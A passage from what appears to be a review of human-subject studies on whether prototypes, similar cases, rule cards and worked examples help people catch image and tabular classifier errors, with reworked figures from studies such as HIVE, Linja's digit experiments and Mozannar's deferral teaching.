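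Guo, Ustun and Hullman's decision-theoretic approach suggests measuring such help by comparing what people achieve with what an ideal user could gain from the explanation. We can estimate this roughly for the income task from Chen and colleagues' published counts. Someone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 62.5%, while someone who reversed the answer only when the AI had misclassified both similar cases would have scored 75%. People scored 71%, although they could also use their own knowledge of American incomes.

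An ideal user could do at least as well as this strategy, which was derived from the same small set of decisions used to score it. If it worked equally well at the AI's ordinary accuracy of 80.8%, it would raise the score to about 87%. A program could apply it without showing anyone an explanation. The auditor would then contribute by catching the errors that the program misses. Across both tasks, 55 decisions involved such errors, and people got 14 of them right.

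## Do prototypes or similar cases help people check image classifiers?

A birdwatcher can tell a Caspian tern from an elegant tern by its heavier bill, but it is hard to write a rule for how heavy the bill has to look in a photograph. Explanations of image classifiers therefore usually consist of pictures, and researchers have tested prototypes mostly on images. They often use CUB, which contains about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species. Few participants know all 200, so they have to judge many of a classifier's answers from the pictures they are shown.

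### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two prototype networks with two kinds of heatmap in 19 studies, each with 50 people. The prototype networks were ProtoPNet, which matches parts of a photograph with stored patches, and ProtoTree, which arranges such patches in a decision tree and checks the photograph for one at each step. The heatmaps came from GradCAM, which draws them for an ordinary network that is already trained, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and shows that evidence in its heatmap.

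In the *agreement task*, people saw one answer with its explanation and said how confident they were that the answer was right. The researchers left out the species' names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of birds.

| Explanation | Right answers people believed | Wrong answers people believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% |
| GradCAM | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% |

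People believed more than half of the wrong answers, whichever explanation format they saw. Prototypes were not consistently better or worse than heatmaps at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. ProtoPNet (prototypes) and BagNet (heatmaps) helped somewhat, but ProtoTree (prototypes) and GradCAM (heatmaps) hardly helped at all.

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But no group judged answers without explanations, because participants who saw neither explanations nor the species' names would have had no basis for judging. So we can't tell how much of the belief came from the explanations and how much from a general readiness to say yes.

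In the *distinction task*, people saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would score 25%. When the classifier was right, people picked the correct answer 71% of the time with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer only 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet. The study reports results for wrong classifications only for these two heatmap methods, so it doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right species after an error.

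People shown heatmaps also had to pick the answer they thought the classifier had given. When the classifier explained with GradCAM was wrong, they identified its answer 54% of the time and the correct answer about half as often. The heatmaps revealed something about the classifier's choice but were almost no help in correcting it.

The prototype explanations were hard to use, even though the researchers had simplified them. A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten prototypes with heatmaps, scores and weights, but participants saw little more than the matched pictures. With ProtoTree, they made only the last two decisions in a tree that can require ten. The studies still took an average of 14 minutes for ProtoPNet and 10 for ProtoTree, compared with about 7 for either heatmap. ProtoTree participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they probably struggled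 with the pictures rather than the tree structure.

Participants also rated how similar the matched pictures looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (*r* = 0.06). For ProtoPNet, the researchers found no significant relation either, but the published *p*-values correspond to a correlation over only ten points, and a test that small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

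### Do the matched parts look alike?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that participants in HIVE gave ratings on a scale that different people may read differently, and that they were not shown the networks' scores. They also object that the rectangle drawn around each matched part could include much more of the picture than the network had responded to. In their own experiments, they outlined the area of strongest response and asked people to choose between pictures instead of rating them.

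In one study, researchers tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and four later networks on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. First, people saw pairs of prototypes and marked one, both or neither as showing a relevant part of the subject. Then they saw pairs of matches, each between a prototype and part of a new photograph, and marked one, both or neither as showing similar things. Finally, they guessed which category the network had chosen.

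| Network | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people found similar | Network's choices people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a network can classify a photograph correctly as long as the photograph is closer to the right category's prototypes than to any other's, even if the match doesn't look good to people. They trained a version of TesNet with one prototype for each of seven kinds of cat and dog, and it was right on about 88% of photographs even though the matched parts had little in common.

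Many of the poor matches must have accompanied correct answers, because all but one of the trained networks classified at least 70% of test photographs correctly. An auditor who treated every odd-looking match as a sign of error would therefore reject many correct answers.

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that people understood the networks. Participants saw the ten strongest prototypes in order, each with a relative score and a category number. They could often answer correctly by choosing the category number that appeared most often near the top, without looking at the pictures. The researchers also left out cases in which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's choice. For ProtoPool, whose categories share prototypes, ten were enough for only 12% of bird photographs. The task also tested forward simulation, in which people predict the network's choice,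 rather than verification, in which they judge whether that choice is correct.

### Marking the parts that match

A program can show people whole photographs of similar cases with the matching parts marked, so they can see both the bird and why it was compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that do this, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which differ in how they pair patches of the photographs. Each finds the 50 training photographs most similar to the new one, then re-ranks them by how well their five best pairs of patches match. It outputs the most common label among the top 20, so the marked patches help determine the classification.

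The researchers tested these displays with 355 people on bird photographs from CUB and with 354 people on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly familiar categories. Each person decided whether the AI was right about each of 30 photographs. Some saw five similar photographs from the category the AI had chosen, with or without marked patches, and others saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Before each decision, everyone saw a few typical photographs of that category, so even the group without an explanation had something like prototypes to compare.

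Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so we can use the published accuracy and acceptance rates to work out how well people did on the right and wrong answers separately.

| Display | Birds: right answers accepted | Birds: wrong answers rejected | ImageNet: right answers accepted | ImageNet: wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 90% | 41% | 92% | 71% |
| Similar photographs | 96% | 33% | 95% | 56% |
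| Marked patches (EMD-Corr) | 85% | 50% | 94% | 64% |
| Marked patches (CHM-Corr) | 86% | 53% | 95% | 60% |

On birds, similar photographs without marks made people more likely to accept the classifier's answers, as in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues. Marked patches made people more likely to reject answers and improved overall accuracy from 65% or 66% to 68% with EMD-Corr and 70% with CHM-Corr. The marks themselves seem to have mattered, because when the researchers hid them but kept the photographs CHM-Corr had chosen, people rejected only 39% of wrong answers and accepted 93% of right ones.

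The researchers suggest that people lost confidence in an answer when the marks fell on background or other uninformative parts. The photographs chosen by matching patches were also more varied. For example, CHM-Corr and the plain-neighbour classifier both mistook a bird of the genus *Sayornis* for an olive-sided flycatcher. All three people who saw CHM-Corr's explanation rejected the answer, while all four who saw plain neighbours accepted it.

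On ImageNet, people who saw no explanation judged 82% of answers correctly, compared with 76% to 79% in the other groups. Most people can recognise a common object such as a toaster without seeing five other examples. However, each group judged a different classifier's answers, and the errors of the classifier without explanations may have been easier to spot. Hiding the marks made no significant difference on these photographs.

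The experiment included far more errors than an auditor would normally see. CHM-Corr was right on 83% of ordinary bird photographs. If people accepted and rejected its answers at the rates in the table, they would judge about 81% correctly, slightly less than the 83% they would get by accepting every answer.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen got better results by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and having people decide the rest. On birds, this raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points with CHM-Corr but lowered it by 0.7 with plain nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.5 points both with CHM-Corr and with no explanation.

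### Photographs from competing species

In that experiment, all the similar photographs came from the species the AI had named. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of display with one that also shows the alternatives. In the study, 33 people saw five photographs from the AI's chosen species, and another 27 saw one photograph from each of the five species the AI ranked most likely. Both groups judged whether the AI's answer was right, and about half the answers were wrong.

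People who saw the competing species rejected 49% of wrong answers, compared with 22% in the other group, but they also accepted fewer right answers, 80% compared with 91%. Their overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 55%. But the classifier was right on 88.6% of ordinary photographs, so 1,000 photographs would contain about 114 errors. At the rates in the experiment, people who saw the competing species would reject about 56 of those errors and 177 right answers, while the other group would reject about 25 errors and 80 right answers.

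| Photographs people see | Errors caught (of 114) | Right answers rejected (of 886) |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the AI's chosen species | 25 | 80 |
| One from each of the five likeliest species | 56 | 179 |

An auditor who saw the competing species would catch 31 more errors but reject 99 more correct answers. That could be worthwhile when identifying poisonous mushrooms but not when labelling holiday photographs of birds.

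Suppose the AI mistakes an elegant tern for a Caspian tern, an error that people shown plain neighbours in the 2022 experiment accepted 13 times. If the explanation is a single prototype of a Caspian tern's black cap, an auditor will find a match, because elegant terns have the same cap. Five photographs of whole Caspian terns would let her compare the bills too, but she may not think to if she doesn't know that another tern looks so similar. If the alternatives include a photograph of an elegant tern, she can see that the cap doesn't distinguish the two species and look for a feature that does.

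A prototype display could also include competing species. ProtoPNet's version of HIVE's distinction task did this, but only for photographs that the network had classified correctly, so it is unclear how well people would notice the network mistaking one tern species for another if they saw prototypes of both.

Photographs of competing species can help reveal the right answer only if the right species is among them. For these bird photographs, the classifier's ten most likely species included the right one 98.6% of the time. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also trained a program to compare the new photograph with its closest match in each likely species. Combining the program's scores with the classifier's raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6% without human review.

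*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports that non-experts were somewhat better at judging an AI's answers when the program selected neighbours by looking for meaningful shared features than when it used distance alone.

### What birdwatchers prefer

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. Some were new to birdwatching, while others worked with birds. Each saw mock-ups of four explanations: a heatmap, similar photographs, named concepts and prototypes. Participants said they preferred concepts and prototypes, which both explain an identification by the bird's parts, and found them similar to the way people reason.

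Participants wanted to use explanations to decide when to trust the app, learn to identify birds, take better photographs and give the developers feedback. An explanation that is poor for catching errors could still be good for some of the other purposes. For example, a beginner may learn where to look on a tern from a prototype of its bill, even if the app names the wrong species.

The interviews did not test whether people could catch errors. People may like an explanation because it is clear and resembles their own reasoning, but it helps them check an answer only if explanations of right and wrong answers look different, and they can't see that difference from one good example. The researchers also had no access to Merlin's classifier, so they used mock-ups, which didn't have to include the poor matches that people often found in real prototype networks.

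Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people who had tried to judge a classifier's answers how much more accurate another model would have to be for them to give up one with explanations. The average was 6 percentage points for low-risk uses and 11 for high-risk ones. Participants valued explanations most for high-risk uses, even though they had believed more than half of the wrong answers when shown these explanations. They also rated their understanding of the explanations lower after learning their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

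Studies of new prototype networks often measure only preference. For example, *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) asked people to rank three networks by how clear their reasoning was and how coherent their prototypes were. Participants found the new network significantly clearer than ProtoPNet, and many complained that ProtoPNet's prototypes were too broad to show which part the network was using. This criticism is useful, but the ranking doesn't measure how well people would catch each network's errors.

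### Newer prototypes

Recent experiments have found a similar weakness. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to existing classifiers. In a test modelled on HIVE, people recognised its correct answers significantly more often than chance, on both birds and ImageNet, but had trouble identifying the wrong ones.

In *ProDG* (2026), participants instead chose which of two explanations fitted a photograph better. One explanation came from the categories the network had responded to most strongly and the other from random categories, which are usually much easier to rule out than similar ones. *DisParQ* (2026) asked people to find which of four marked regions the network had matched to a prototype, which tests whether they can predict the network's behaviour rather than check its classifications.

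*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tests whether the regions in an explanation contain the information that the network used. It studies vision transformers, networks that mix information from all over an image, and processes each highlighted region separately from the rest. The existing part- and prototype-based networks it tested lost most of their accuracy, so an auditor who examined only the highlighted wing or bill would have missed much of what determined the answer.

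One network processes the parts separately from the start. In a pilot study with 33 people, its explanations helped participants identify the true category and predict the network's answer more often than those of two other part-based networks. Participants' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right, though the difference was significant for only one of the two comparisons. The study is too small to establish whether more faithful prototypes make people better at catching errors, but it did measure both prediction and knowledge of the true category.

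Prototypes also let an auditor look for faults before the network has classified any new photographs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added misleading patches to training photographs of birds and trained a ProtoPNet on them. Among its 1,509 prototypes, they found 27 that clearly showed the patches instead of birds. The researchers knew what to look for because they had added the patches themselves.

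## Can auditors be taught where a classifier fails?

An auditor who already knows that a classifier outputs "edible" for mushrooms cut above the soil can check the stem before she reads any explanation. Researchers have tried to teach people about such failures before they start checking decisions. The training uses rules and past cases to show where the classifier tends to go wrong, rather than to explain a single output, and the auditor has to remember them. The experiments below tested rules and exemplars but not prototypes.

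### Rule cards for a digit classifier

Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, trained psychology students to predict the errors of a simple classifier that labeled 89.2% of new handwritten digits correctly. Students saw a digit, such as a 4, and predicted whether the classifier would label it 4 or 9. They could read digits themselves, so to predict well, they had to know which ones the classifier would get wrong.

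Each student worked through four pairs of labels, with a different kind of training and 32 test digits for each pair. Linja rotated the pairs so that no one kind of training always had the easiest digits. She chose the digits so that the program was wrong on half of them, and told the students this. Guessing would score 50%.

In Study 1, 58 students saw 40 examples for each pair and no rules. They scored 51% after seeing only correct classifications, 56% after seeing only errors, and 55% or 56% after seeing both, depending on whether the examples were in separate blocks. Examples of errors helped significantly, but only by a few points. Students had to work out for themselves what the misclassified digits had in common. That may have been very little, because Linja had chosen the digits without regard to any pattern.

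For the later studies, she searched for visual patterns in the program's errors. For example, the program often labelled a 4 with a closed top as a 9, and a 0 with a gap as a 6. For each pattern, she counted the program's outputs on 100 digits with the feature and 100 without it, and kept the two strongest patterns for each pair.

Students learned these patterns from *rule cards*. Each card is a single page with the rule in words, pictures of digits that follow it and digits that don't, how often it holds, and a short summary. Rule cards are a form of *cognitive tutorial*, training that Mueller and colleagues developed to explain how an AI behaves in general. Students had to spend at least a minute on each card. In the full training, they then practised predicting the program's output. After each answer, they found out whether they were right, which rule applied and why.

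| Training | What students received | Study 2 (51 students) | Study 3 (45 students) | Study 4 (46 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 65% | 73% | 74% |
| Exemplars | Correctly and incorrectly classified digits | 69% | 81% | not tested |
| Rule card | Rules with examples | not tested | not tested | 85% |
| Practice | Practice digits, with feedback | 73% | 87% | 88% |
| Full rule training | Rule cards, then practice with feedback | 73% | 92% | 91% |

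Full rule training did significantly better than exemplars in both studies that compared them, by 4 points in Study 2 and 11 in Study 3. In Study 4, it did significantly better than the rule card alone, but not significantly better than practice alone.

### How the design favoured rules

The rule cards contained examples, so these studies compared rules plus examples with examples alone, and no group saw a rule without pictures. In Study 3, the cards showed the same digits as the exemplar training, so the choice of digits can't explain the difference. But the cards also sorted the digits by whether they followed the rule, and the sorting might have helped even without the written rule. The minimum viewing time may also have helped.

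Full rule training also included practice with feedback, while students in the exemplar condition only looked at digits, so some of the 11-point difference may come from practice. A fairer comparison would let both groups practise and tell the exemplar group only whether each answer was right. The practice-only condition doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of rules, because in Linja's method the feedback explains the relevant rule. For example, a student who gets a closed 4 wrong reads that the classifier often labels closed 4s as 9s, and so learns the rule even without a card.

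The high share of errors made rules about errors more reliable than usual. Suppose three-quarters of the misclassified zeros have a gap, compared with a quarter of the correctly classified ones. If half of all zeros are errors, a zero with a gap is an error 75% of the time. At the program's ordinary error rate, 1,000 zeros would include about 108 errors, 81 of them with a gap, and about 223 correctly classified zeros with a gap. A zero with a gap would then be an error only 27% of the time. Following the rule would predict 75% of outputs correctly, while always expecting the right label would predict 89%. An auditor could still use a gap as a reason to check a label again, but most of the labels rejected because of a gap would be correct.

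In Studies 3 and 4, Linja also chose every digit to fit exactly one rule. Students therefore never met an error that the rules didn't cover, or a digit on which two rules disagreed. This probably made the rules look much more useful than they would be on ordinary digits. When Linja measured the rule about gaps, the program labelled 78 of 100 zeros with a gap as 6 and 60 of 100 closed zeros as 0. Someone who applied that rule to all 200 would have predicted the program's label correctly 69% of the time. After full training, students in Study 3 averaged 92% across the four pairs. The rule about gaps is only one of eight, but a difference this large suggests that the test digits followed the rules unusually well.

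Even untrained students scored well above 50%, perhaps because a 4 with a closed top looks like a 9 to people too. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, its errors are harder to guess from the animal's appearance. Training might help more with such errors because people are less likely to expect them, but someone has to find the pattern before it can be taught.

Linja also tried the method on a more complicated system, Tesla's self-driving software. She wrote four rules from drivers' posts on social media, including one that the car tends to drive in the middle of residential roads without lane markings. In Study 5, 47 students learned two of the rules and then predicted what the car would do next in 12 video clips. Linja reports scores 30% higher with training than without it. The experiment had no exemplar condition, and students predicted driving rather than classifications.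 Their trust in the system fell during the study, which might be useful for people whose job is to notice its mistakes.

### Learning when to let the AI answer

An auditor who can predict errors still has to act on those predictions. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught people when to answer a question themselves and when to leave it to an AI. The teaching began with individual cases, but participants turned each one into a rule in their own words.

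Their method for choosing the cases assumes that people learn much as exemplar theories of categorisation describe. When a new case is similar enough to one from training, a person applies the lesson she learned from that case. If several are similar enough, she gives more weight to the closest. Otherwise, she falls back on whatever she did before training. Each teaching case *i* has a similarity threshold γᵢ, and its lesson applies to the region of cases whose similarity to it is greater than γᵢ. A program selects the cases in three steps:

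1. For every case in a labelled dataset, it works out whether the person or the AI is likely to do better.
2. It considers each case as a possible teaching example, with different thresholds. In the version tested on people, it allows only regions where the same choice is best throughout, such as "let the AI answer".
3. It adds the case and threshold that would most reduce the imagined person's errors, then repeats the search with that lesson included.

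Mozannar and colleagues prove that, if people learned this way, the chosen set would achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size. The guarantee does not cover people who draw a different lesson from a case.

The researchers tested the method with 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Like auditors, the crowdworkers had to judge where the AI was reliable, although the task was not classification. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 clusters by topic and made the simulated AI always right on some clusters and always wrong on the others.

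Fifty people learned from nine teaching questions. They answered each question, then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have left the question to the AI. Next, they saw two contrasting questions, one just inside the region and one just outside it, along with ten words typical of the region. They then wrote down a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is good at soccer". Their lessons stayed on the screen during the test, which had 15 questions. The AI would get seven of them right. People could let the AI answer a question, but they couldn't see its answer before deciding.

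Another group saw 18 examples with important words highlighted by LIME and wrote lessons for half of them, but saw no contrasting questions or descriptions of regions. A third group received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before choosing. The scores below measure how closely the words of the final answers matched the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Group | All questions | Questions people answered themselves | Questions people left to the AI |
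|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with regions | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught with LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

The people taught with regions didn't see the AI's answers, but did about as well overall as the untaught group. They were significantly better on the questions they answered themselves, but worse on those they left to the AI. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that untaught people may have used the AI button as a quick way to submit an answer they already agreed with. Because no group had neither the teaching nor the AI's answers, the experiment can't show how much the teaching improved scores.

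Only 25 of the 50 people taught with regions wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. Those who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The lessons may have caused the difference, but people who work out the right lesson may also be better at answering questions.

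The program might choose better examples if it had data on which questions people find hard. In one simulation, artificial learners fell 6.4 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy after 30 examples when the program had this data, and 13.5 points short when it didn't. Without teaching, they fell 16.7 points short. The experiment with people did not use this data, so its results may underestimate what the method can do.

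A bigger problem is that real errors may not form regions that people can learn. Mozannar and colleagues first examined one of the best question-answering models of the time but found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI instead. Their experiment shows that about half of people can learn a very clear pattern of failure from nine cases, but not that a real classifier's failures would be as easy to describe.

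Later work gives people a written description instead of asking them to infer one. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) find groups of similar cases where people need to change how they use the AI, for example because they trust it too much. A language model describes each group, then refines the description by contrasting the group with other cases. People learn the resulting rules in training, called onboarding, before they work with the AI. In studies of object detection and question answering, the researchers found that the method could make people and AI more accurate together.

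A description of this kind could help the people who failed to write the right lesson in the 2021 experiment, but an inaccurate one can mislead them. If a language model describes a group of misclassified mushrooms as "white mushrooms in grass" when they actually share a cut stem, an auditor will look for errors in the wrong places. The description therefore needs its own fidelity test, on cases the language model didn't use to write it. Mozannar and colleagues evaluate the search for groups and the descriptions separately, which makes it easier to tell which one failed.

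A program that can find the regions where an AI fails could also send cases in those regions to a person automatically. Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for teaching people instead. The law may require a person to make the final decision, and that person may know something the AI doesn't. People can also adapt when conditions change, while a program trained on old data may keep sending them the wrong cases. But lessons can also go out of date. Linja proposes giving users new rule cards after the AI is updated that show both the old behaviour and the new, so that experienced users can unlearn what is no longer true.

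### Practice without a stated rule

Auditors might not need rules if they could learn a classifier's weaknesses by seeing enough of its decisions. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 149 people and a classifier that decided whether photographs were related to baseball. Most of the unrelated photographs showed other sports. For each of 60 photographs, people gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's and then saw its actual answer, without being told any rule.

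The photographs came in three blocks of 20, and the classifier was right on 14 in each block. One group saw only the photographs themselves. In the second and third blocks, the other group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues found these neighbours using a two-dimensional map of the photographs, based on features that a neural network extracted.

| Group | Correct predictions in block 1 (of 20) | Block 2 | Block 3 |
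|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Practice with similar photographs from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

After 40 photographs with feedback, people in the practice-only group still did worse than the 14 they would have scored by always predicting that the classifier would be right. Showing people similar photographs improved their predictions significantly, but only just enough to beat this strategy. These photographs stayed on the screen while people made their predictions, so the result doesn't show that people had learned something they could use without them.

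Participants' comments suggest why practice alone helped so little. One person who did well decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves. Another wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." In Linja's studies, where feedback included the rule, students who only practised scored 73% in Study 2 and 87% and 88% in the next two studies. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but feedback may teach people much more when it includes the reason for an error as well as the output. Hand-picked cases may also help. Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which seven such cases made crowdworkers better at detecting an AI's failures in answering questions about pictures.

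People who saw the similar photographs became less accurate at judging for themselves whether a photograph showed baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% in the second, when the neighbours appeared, and was 93.4% in the third. The group without neighbours stayed at about 98%. The researchers had chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other category, and these neighbours seem to have influenced what people saw, much as similar cases overrode a known rule in Allen and Brooks's experiments. An auditor who learns to predict a classifier may therefore also start to share its mistakes.

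### Do rules and examples work better together?

Rules and examples together probably prepare auditors better than examples alone, but the rule may add little. In Study 4, students who saw rule cards without practice scored 11 points higher than with no training. In Study 3, exemplars without practice raised scores by 8 points. The 3-point difference is only a rough estimate of what the written rule added, because it compares different students and Linja did not test it statistically. The 11-point advantage of full rule training is better established, but it includes the effect of practice.

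It is still unknown whether rules with examples are better than rules alone. None of these experiments taught a rule without examples. The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues did, but no group in it saw both rules and examples.

Examples are likely to help because a rule about closed 4s leaves unclear how small the gap at the top must be for a 4 to count as closed. Pictures on either side of the boundary can show this. The rule saves people from working out which of the many differences between the pictures matters, a step that half of the people taught with regions got wrong. But examples can distract people from a rule.

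An experiment could settle the question by training one group with rules, another with examples and a third with both, giving each group the same training time and amount of practice. It would have to test all three groups on a random sample of the classifier's decisions, including errors that none of the rules describe.

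## Does the best format depend on the structure of the category?

Linja could write a rule such as "a 4 with a closed top often gets the label 9" because one visible feature identified many of the errors. Nobody could write an equally short rule for how heavy a tern's bill has to look. These cases differ in *category structure*, which is how a category's members are spread across the possible combinations of features. If one or two features determine membership, a short rule describes the category. If the members resemble a typical case, a prototype may describe it better. If the members have little in common, an auditor may need to see many of them.

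### An illustration with eight objects

The eight objects from the 1961 study by Shepard and his colleagues are simple enough that we can work out what an auditor can learn from each format. The calculations below are an illustration, not data, and assume that the auditor uses each explanation in the most obvious way.

Three digits give each object's colour, shape and size, in that order, with 1 for black, triangular or large and 0 for white, circular or small. A small black triangle is therefore 110. The auditor has to judge an object that the explanation doesn't show. Her exemplars are the object's three neighbours, which each differ from it in one feature and are shown with their true labels. Her prototypes are the averages of the two categories.

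| Type | Category A | Shortest rule for A using "and" and "or" | Averages of A and B | Neighbours with the same label as the object (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100, 101, 110, 111 | Black | Differ in colour | 2 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | Black and triangular, or white and circular | Identical | 1 |
| IV | 011, 101, 110, 111 | Black and triangular, or black and large, or triangular and large | Differ in all three features | 3 for 111 and 000, 1 for the other six |
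| VI | 001, 010, 100, 111 | Four combinations of three features each | Identical | 0 |

Any of the three formats works for Type I, because the rule has one condition, the averages differ only in colour, and two of each object's three neighbours always have the right label. But if a program uses real objects as prototypes, its choice of objects matters. With 111 and 011, which differ only in colour, the nearer prototype always has the right label. With 111 and 000, the auditor would misjudge 100 and 011, because each is closer to the other category's prototype.

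For Type IV, 111 and 000 are ideal prototypes. *Cobweb* (2024) describes the members of each category as sharing two of three features with their prototype, so the nearer prototype always gives the right category. Neighbours are much less helpful, because an auditor who followed the majority of them would misjudge six of the eight objects. For example, 110 belongs to A, but of its three neighbours, only 111 belongs to A, while 100 and 010 belong to B.

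Average prototypes are useless for Type II, because half of the objects in each category are black, half are triangular and half are large. The neighbours are misleading too, since two of the three always have the wrong label. They become informative once the auditor ignores size, which is irrelevant, because 110 then matches 111 exactly and has the same label. A program could help by leaving size out when it measures similarity. It could also show two prototypes per category, such as 110 and 000 for A and 100 and 010 for B, which together are enough to classify all eight objects.

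People do not always discover on their own that size is irrelevant. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) notes that children and animals, unlike adults, find Type II harder than Types III to V.

In Type VI, every neighbour has the opposite label. A program would have to show all eight objects as prototypes, because any object it left out would be next to one with the wrong label. An anchor would have to name all three features, so it would apply to no other object. *Cobweb* describes the members as special cases with no common structure, but a counting rule does sort them. An object belongs to A if it has an odd number of the features black, triangular and large. An auditor could also get every label right by reversing the neighbours' labels, but only if she already understood the category.

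Suppose the true category is Type IV but the classifier uses only colour. It wrongly puts 100 in A and 011 in B. If instead colour alone decides the true category but the classifier requires at least two of the three features, it gets the same two objects wrong. The table shows what happens if the auditor rejects every answer that conflicts with her explanation.

| What the auditor goes by | Type IV category, classifier uses colour | Type I category, classifier uses two of three features |
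|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rule | Catches 0 of 2 errors, rejects 0 of 6 right answers | Catches 0 of 2 errors, rejects 0 of 6 right answers |
| The nearer of the prototypes 111 and 000 | Catches 2, rejects 0 | Catches 0, rejects 0 |
| The majority of the three neighbours | Catches 0, rejects 4 | Catches 2, rejects 0 |

Prototypes are perfect for the first category and neighbours for the second. Checking outputs against the classifier's own rule reveals no errors in either category, because every output follows that rule.

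The illustration probably makes exemplars look worse than they are in practice. With only eight objects, even the closest neighbour differs in a third of its features. A classifier with thousands of training cases can usually find much closer neighbours, which are more likely to share the true label. Real features also differ in how easily people notice them, and an auditor may not weigh all neighbours equally.

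### Rules for mushrooms and weights for wine

*Rules or Weights?* tested whether the best explanation depends on the data. It compared rules with weights, a kind of feature score, in 27,600 trials with 340 participants. It did not test exemplars or prototypes.

One small neural network sorted wines by quality and another sorted mushrooms by edibility, each from six features. The researchers renamed the categories "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Some participants saw a decision tree, where the path for one wine might go from high alcohol to low vinegar taint to high sulphates and end at Type 2. Others saw a weight for each feature. They could multiply each value by its weight and add up the results, and the sign of the total determined the category. A third group saw a tree on some trials and weights on others.

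Weights suit a category in which each feature always counts in the same direction. In Type IV, for example, an object gets one point for each typical feature and belongs to the category if it scores at least two. No set of weights can sort Type II, because being black counts towards A for triangles and against it for circles. The researchers describe the mushroom data as less linear than the wine data, so we expect rules to do better on mushrooms.

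In the first part of the study, participants predicted the network's output. Guessing would score 50%. The tree and the weights each matched the network on 90% of the test cases, so someone who followed either perfectly would score 90%.

| Data and explanation | Correct with the explanation in view | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, rules | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mushrooms, weights | 65.6% | No significant difference |
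| Wine, rules | 74.8% | 63.9% |
| Wine, weights | No significant difference | 72.3% |

Rules were significantly better than weights for mushrooms when participants could see the explanation. Weights were significantly better for wine, but only when participants had to remember the explanation. An auditor who can keep the rules on screen may therefore lose little by using them for wine.

Rules were harder to recall than to read on both datasets. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 24 students explained their reasoning aloud. One remembered a threshold from the wrong part of the tree and compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72. People who used weights could often manage by remembering only which features pushed the total up or down and judging the size of each value from a bar on the screen.

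Participants then had to change one feature of a case to change the network's output. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly.

Simulations with CoXAM, the researchers' computer model of human reasoning, suggest why rules did poorly. In the wine simulations, one strategy, moving a value across a threshold in the tree, changed the tree's output 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. The tree agreed with the network on most wines, but its thresholds were not where the network's output changed. An auditor who uses such a tree to judge borderline cases could wrongly expect the network's output to change at those thresholds.

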